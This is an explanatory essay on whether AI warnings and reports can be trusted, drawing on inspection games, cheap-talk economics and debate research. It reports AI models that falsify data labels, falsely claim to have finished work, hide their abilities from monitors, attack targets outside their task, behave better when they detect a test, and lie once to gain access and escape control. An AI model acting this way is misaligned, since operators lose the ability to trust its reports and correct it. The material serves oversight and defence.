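Some software flaw detectors have learned not to report flaws. *VULPO* (2025) explains that correctly labeling safe code is much easier than finding a vulnerability and naming its type. If both earn the same reward, a model can score well by calling nearly everything safe. *From SFT to RL* (2026) reports the same result. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a model got a lower reward when it found a vulnerability but named the wrong type, and the share of flaws it missed rose sharply.

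*VULPO* increased the rewards and penalties for vulnerable code and scored the model's reasoning. It tested the resulting model on pairs of functions, one with a known vulnerability and one in which programmers had fixed it. The published scores imply these rates.

| Training of the same small model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 9% | 5% |
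| Worked examples only | 17% | 5% |
| Worked examples, then the new rewards | 28% | 12% |

The new rewards helped the model find more flaws, but it still missed 72% of them, and false alarms more than doubled. A warning's likelihood ratio fell from about 3.2 after the worked examples to 2.4 after the new rewards, so each warning became weaker evidence of a flaw. The model has four billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the percentages won't carry over to those, though a larger model can still learn from a lopsided reward.

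### Findings that models invent

Many language models report faults in sound work far more often than they miss real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of chip designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. The designs in each pair had the same specification, but one contained a bug. Each model saw one design at a time and had to decide whether it was correct. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

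Eleven of the 12 models missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs. Their false alarm rates varied much more, from 2% to 59%. Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, and others invented requirements about timing or coding style that the specification did not contain.

Half of the designs in the test had bugs. If only one in ten did, and the error rates stayed the same, about 86% of the warnings from Claude Haiku 5.5 would be true, compared with 16% for the older GPT-4.1. Over-reporting is therefore avoidable, but buyers can't assume that a newer model is free of it, since GPT-5.4 rejected 29% of correct designs.

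Even a correct warning can come with an invented explanation. Mahmud checked the explanations for 1,309 correctly flagged bugs and found that 94% named the real defect. Some of the others described a defect that did not exist.

Asking the same model again didn't help. When three models answered each question five times, they gave the same verdict all five times in at least 93% of cases. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to write its reasoning before its verdict. An instruction to reason carefully had no such effect when the verdict still came first. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more.

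Agreement among many copies can be just as misleading. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some had instructions to argue against the finding.

None of these experiments traced the invented findings back to the models' training, so rewards are only one possible cause. Some false findings may result from a more thorough search. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), about an OpenAI model that criticises code, found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Lowering a detector's threshold similarly increases both false alarms and real detections.

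### False reports of completed work

An AI agent that reports a check it never ran gives the operator a clean result with no evidence behind it. In the earlier gearbox example, a clean inspection lowered the chance of a fault from 60% to 32%. If the inspector skipped three in ten inspections and reported them as clean, the chance of a fault after a clean report would be 44%.

In coding tasks, OpenAI counted models' false statements about completed actions, checks, access to tools and work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI had picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so it expects lower rates in normal use.

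OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstated confidence and false claims of success, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. The company attributes most misbehaviour in coding to the models being too eager to finish the task and interpreting the user's instructions too generously. A false report of success can badly mislead an operator even if the model has no aim beyond finishing the task.

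A model can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was more likely to obey instructions to say something it knew was false if it judged the harm to be low. A business that wanted to reassure customers could exploit this by instructing the model to play down faults.

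*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on two kinds of software engineering task, labelled "active" and "passive" deception, and found very large differences between models. The overall deception rates were 50% on the active tasks and 64% on the passive ones. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 3% of the active tasks and none of the passive ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 91% on the active tasks, and Kimi K2.6 reached 99% on the passive ones. GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of the active tasks and 44% of the passive ones, so a test of active deception alone would have made it seem almost perfectly honest.

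### Signs of a model's own aims

A test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, comes closer to a strategic false report. In it, models worked on a simulated research project about AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or did not correct them.

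In another 20,000 runs, the instructions included a statement that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified nothing in these runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at the earlier rate. It may have falsified labels earlier to serve an aim related to AI welfare, and stopped because the new instructions made falsification work against that aim. Or the added statement may simply have made the model more careful.

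A model can also send a warning that nobody asked for. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. Given command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it often took bold action, such as emailing journalists or the police. Anthropic cautioned that such reports could be wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An outsider could plant that information and lead the model to accuse an innocent person, even if the model had no motive of its own to do so. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that the law has yet to settle who is liable for a wrongful report.

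### Role-play or a real tendency

A sceptic can argue that these tests show models playing a part that the researchers wrote for them, and there is some evidence for this. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, that fell to two of 500.

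The AISI also found that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and was sometimes right about flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

A model can be wrong about what is real. The AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task. Anthropic has described tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Staff would still respond to a false alarm that a model raised because it thought it was in an exercise.

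A model may also behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested, which can make it look safer than it is. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly for this reason and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

The role-play argument is strongest against claims about motives and against exact rates from invented scenarios. Role-play explains less of the false reporting in the tasks OpenAI replayed from real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in only 9.6% of those runs, fewer than the 13.6% flagged for minor misbehaviour.

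### What monitoring of real use has found

Neither Anthropic's summary of its monitoring nor OpenAI's system card describes a confirmed case of a deployed model issuing a false warning for its own ends. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions and no strategic deception over long tasks. It did find that in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions while trying to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

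OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Its monitor has assigned that level only by mistake or in staged tests. It assigned no such flag in 54,218 replayed tasks, so Astra probably takes such actions in fewer than one in 18,000 tasks, if the monitor would catch every case.

That assumption is doubtful. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model covertly held back its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks, though this is one researcher's suspicion and not a finding.

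The monitoring also covers only the two companies' own models, mostly doing work unrelated to warnings. Factory or hospital records might already include a strategic false warning that no one has recognized, because a technician who found nothing wrong would write "no fault found" whether the warning was strategic or an honest mistake.

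## Inspecting when the warning may be a lie

A system that chooses its warnings to get a response may warn honestly every time until a lie becomes worthwhile, so its past PPV is a poor guide to whether its next warning is true.

Comparing an AI's output with known facts does not solve this. Doctors know from existing data how well cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, works in patients under 40, so they could require an AI's predictions to match. *Friend or Foe* (2025) concludes that such a rule is not enough to restrain an AI with the wrong aims. Suppose the treatment helps 60 of 100 young patients. An AI that recommends it for 60 of them fits the data, even if it picks all 40 patients the treatment will not help and only 20 of the 60 it will.

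An AI can also hide a fault when an inspection would make it lose something, such as control of a machine. The operator then sees the same screen as on a day when nothing is wrong.

### Messages that cost nothing to send

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose response affects them both. If the two want somewhat different responses, the sender reveals only which of several broad ranges its information falls into.

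Suppose an AI measures a machine's wear on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The operator wants to do an amount of maintenance equal to the wear, and the AI wants 0.1 more. If the operator believed the AI's exact figures, the AI would add 0.1 to each. The operator would learn to subtract it, the AI would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

The AI's messages can still be credible if "low" means wear below 0.3 and "high" means wear above it. The operator then does 0.15 of maintenance for "low" and 0.65 for "high", the middle of each range. When the wear is exactly 0.3, the AI wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie about which range the wear is in. But if the AI wants at least 0.25 more maintenance than the operator does, no message is credible.

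An operator should therefore give little weight to small differences in severity scores if the sender gains from a stronger response. The model also assumes that the operator knows how much the sender's preferences differ from the operator's own, which nobody can yet measure reliably for an AI.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, withholding information tends to count against the sender, because a sender with good evidence would have shown it. Similarly, if an AI could easily have attached a reproducer to its report of a software flaw and did not, a maintainer has reason to doubt the report. The inference is weaker when the AI may have tried to build a reproducer and failed.

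### Paying to verify a claim

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied deals in which only the owner of a business knows how well it has done, and the other side can find out only through a costly audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The owner pays a fixed sum and is audited only after claiming to have earned too little to pay it. Auditing an owner who pays in full would be a waste, because nobody gains by pretending to have enough money.

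An operator with few inspectors can apply the same principle by first checking the warnings that would benefit the sender if believed. A warning that leads only to more scrutiny of the AI is less suspicious than one that leads the operator to give the AI a password.

Townsend also showed that checking a random share of such claims can be better than checking all of them. Auditing fewer claims costs less, and the threat of an audit can still keep the owner honest. He pointed out that bank and tax audits are partly random.

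### How often to check

Mathematicians have studied how often to check since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. In what they call an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources decides when to check, and the other side decides whether to cheat.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket pays a fine only if an inspector comes, so dodging the fare stops being worthwhile when the chance of a check is above the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that threshold would be 5%.

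Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

His model of treaty inspections leads to a similar rule, which also applies to false warnings. Suppose a lie gains the sender G if nobody checks it and costs the sender L if an inspector exposes it. If the operator checks a share q of warnings and each check is always right, the average gain from a lie is

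(1 − q) × G − q × L

If an AI gains G from a false warning that goes unexposed and loses L from one that is exposed, it can expect to lose by lying when the share of warnings the operator checks, q, is above G / (G + L). If G is 1 and L is 4, the operator has to check more than 20% of warnings. If checks expose only some of the lies they examine, the operator has to divide the required rate by the share they expose.

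| Gain from an unchecked lie | Loss if exposed | Share to check if checks expose every lie | Share to check if they expose 70% of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No share is enough | No share is enough |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 29% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% | No share is enough |

The first row helps explain curl's trouble with fake reports. Banned senders could open new accounts, so another fake report would still be worth trying even if curl checked every one.

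Penalties can fall on honest senders, because an inspector who finds nothing wrong has shown that the warning was false, not that the sender lied. Avenhaus includes such wrongful accusations in his model. Suppose inspections expose 90% of liars but also condemn 10% of honest senders, who then lose the same amount. With G at 1 and L at 4, the required inspection rate rises to about 24%. As in training, penalizing every false warning can also teach an honest sender to stay silent. An operator should therefore save heavy penalties for clear signs of deceit, such as an invented log entry.

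An inspector gains from announcing the rate of checks if the other side believes it. In Avenhaus's model, the other side sometimes cheats if the inspector keeps the plan secret, but behaves legally if the inspector commits to it publicly. von Stengel (2016) found in *Recursive inspection games* that the same is true of a series of inspections, as long as some inspections remain. The operator should publish the rate but not the times, and keep the sender from learning that the month's inspections are over.

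### Whether deterrence works on an AI

A fare dodger minds paying a €60 fine, but an AI may not value anything an operator can take away. This matters less during training, because a penalty makes the penalised behaviour less likely whether or not the model cares about the penalty. Once a company is using the model, an inspector's findings usually don't change it until the developer retrains it.

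In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied an inspection game to training. One model wrote code or declined to answer, another decided whether to flag the result as wrong, and a third program kept adjusting the rewards for both. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced coding hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried.

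Their theory also predicts that when harsh penalties make cheating rare, a checker rewarded for each catch has less reason to check, so cheating becomes worthwhile again. In the basic version of their model, a heavier penalty reduces the number of checks but leaves the long-run level of honesty unchanged. An organisation that praises its inspectors only for the lies they find could have the same problem. Fixing the rate of checks in advance avoids this.

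Under the deterrence formula, an operator could also deter lying with very rare checks if the penalty were large enough. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes this for AI, with penalties inversely proportional to the chance of detection. It quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that the less certain a punishment is, the harsher it has to be.

The idea did badly in an experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026). They trained a small model using scores from an imperfect grader that rewarded confident details even when they were invented. A better grader audited a random share of the answers and penalized the model when the first grader had overrated one by too much. The experiment varied the audit rate and the size of the penalty but kept their product constant, so in theory every combination should have deterred equally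 well.

When Wang and colleagues audited 20% of answers with a fine of 5, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and a fine of 50, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. The researchers think rare, large fines made training erratic because a few fined answers dominated each adjustment. The models had only one to two billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. But a developer who wants honest warnings should not count on severe penalties to make up for infrequent checks.

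They also tried a predictable rule, which triggered an audit whenever two graders disagreed by more than a set amount. Slightly more answers than expected then fell just below that limit, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random checks to triggered ones so that AI agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

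### Recognised tests and single lies

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses this case to argue that AI testers should allow for the same behaviour, whether or not an AI has desires in any deeper sense.

One response is to make tests look like real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses what happens if an AI can't tell tests from real tasks. An AI with the wrong aims may then reveal itself in a test, or behave well in real tasks because each might be a test.

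The benefit shrinks quickly if the AI recognises some of the tests. Suppose a quarter of its tasks are tests in which the operator would notice a lie, and lying benefits the AI only if fewer than 20% are tests. An AI that recognises none of the tests does better by being honest. If it recognises 60% of them, it can behave well in those and gain by lying in the remaining tasks, only about 12% of which are tests.

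If an operator inspects real warnings, chosen at random after the AI has sent them, the AI has no test to recognise. It could still detect a pattern if the inspectors never work at weekends or never open a particular machine.

Deterrence is weakest against a sender that needs to lie only once. If a single false warning would get an AI a password that lets it escape the operator's control, the gain could far exceed any penalty. The operator would then have to check almost every warning, and even that would not deter the AI if the checks missed some lies (see the last row of the table). A model that expects its developer to replace it soon may also have little to lose.

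Inspections can catch lies even when they don't deter them. If an operator checks a random 20% of warnings and the checks are always right, the chance of catching a single lie is only 20%, but the chance of catching at least one of ten lies is 89%. If a warning calls for an irreversible action, the operator should always check it before acting, because finding the lie afterwards will not undo the action.

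### Keeping the sender out of the inspection

The operator should choose the instrument, time and place of an inspection. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL's plan for investigating the antenna unit sent an astronaut outside the ship. An AI's suggestions about where to look can still be useful, but someone who can falsify a reading will want the inspector to rely on it. The inspector should therefore also take a reading that the AI did not suggest.

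Before acting, the operator should also ask what the warning would make people do and who would gain from that if the warning were false. A provisional action is safest when it limits the harm from a real event without benefiting a possible liar.

| What the warning calls for | Who might gain if it is false | A safer provisional action |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a security camera that is overheating | Someone who wants to enter unseen | Post a guard before switching it off |
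| Giving a new account access because an intruder controls the old one | Whoever controls the new account | Suspend the old account and grant no new access |
| Paying a supplier through a different bank because of fraud at the old one | The owner of the new bank account | Hold the payment and phone the supplier on a known number |
| Letting one AI system take over from another that seems faulty | The AI taking over, or its developer | Let staff make the decisions for now |

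Provisional responses also make lying less attractive. If the response reduces the gain from a lie from 1 to 0.1 and the loss from being caught stays at 4, the operator needs to check only about 2.4% of warnings to deter lying. This doesn't work if the sender wants the disruption the response causes. A competitor who wants a factory to stop for an hour succeeds if the operator shuts it down for that long as a precaution.

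### Silent cases and planted cases

Checking only the cases an AI reports can give it a reason to report less. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. A checker could test a report by changing a part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed, but could run only a few such tests.

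If the checker concentrates on the parts that a model has called important, the model can avoid every test by calling nothing important. But a bonus for each reported part rewards the model for naming parts that had no influence. Reserving 10% of the tests for parts chosen without regard to the report was enough to make honest reporting better for the model than reporting nothing.

Five commercial models followed these incentives when told the payoffs, but much less when they had to work them out from experience. An AI in ordinary use may therefore not respond to an inspection rule as the theory predicts, even if it has something to hide. Random inspections of cases where the AI gave no warning are still worth doing, because they also correct for verification bias.

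An operator can measure an AI's honesty with less work by planting cases with known answers. A security team can stage a harmless mock attack, and a maintainer can insert known flaws into a private copy of a program. If the maintainer plants 30 flaws, an AI that conceals one flaw in ten has only a 4% chance of reporting them all. The operator should also include sound code that looks suspicious, since an AI that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

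A planted case has to look ordinary to the AI without causing a real emergency. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated missile attack appeared on the live display. Whoever plants a case should therefore tell the people who would respond to it, but keep that message out of any system the AI can read.

### When the inspector understands less than the AI

An inspector doesn't need to understand how an AI reached a conclusion if the AI can supply evidence that is very hard to fake. Finding the two prime factors of a huge number can take months, but anyone with a computer can check them in a moment by multiplying them. Similarly, a software flaw can be hard to find, but an inspector can confirm it by running a reproducer, which is code that triggers the flaw.

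Inspection is easier when the AI claims that something exists than when it claims that something does not. One example can support the claim that a program has a flaw, but no single example can support the claim that it is safe. An operator can sometimes ask the AI for a claim that is easier to check. For example, a prediction that a gearbox will fail within a month is hard to test in advance, but if the AI claims that a particular gear tooth is cracked, a technician can examine that tooth with an ultrasound probe. The AI could still mislead the operator by describing a real but harmless crack.

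Many warnings come without this kind of evidence, so the operator has to judge an argument from a system that knows more than they do. Relying on that system alone is risky. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges answering questions about Covid and the climate became much less accurate when a single adviser confidently argued for the wrong answer. They were less easily misled when a second adviser argued the opposite case, a setup researchers call debate.

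Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, and about half began with a false belief about it. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong AI model raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from one adviser made no significant difference.

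Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. A company that replaces its human inspectors with a cheaper AI model therefore can't assume debate will help the model too.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem was right, with or without comments from a critic. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

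The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, but an operator can test both conditions on old warnings before relying on a critic.

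In another format, two advisers try to settle their differences step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate but made the stronger judges' results slightly worse. The format seems riskier when a warning may be a lie, because two advisers with the same aim could agree on a false story.

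Training makes a weak judge's job harder, because the stronger model can learn what the judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected an answer kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. It reached 77.3% when the researchers instead rewarded answers they knew to be correct.

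The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. An operator using an AI critic should therefore plant some true warnings, to see whether the critic talks people out of believing those too.

None of these experiments involved warnings about machines, networks or patients, and a verdict based on debate alone can be a poor check. In the running example, a check that confirmed 60% of real events and 40% of false alarms was the best choice only when the warning had an 8% to 10% chance of being true. The people in the study by Carro and colleagues were right slightly less than 60% of the time. A critic is more useful to an operator if it points to something someone can look up, such as a log entry showing that the suspected intruder's computer was switched off at the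 time.
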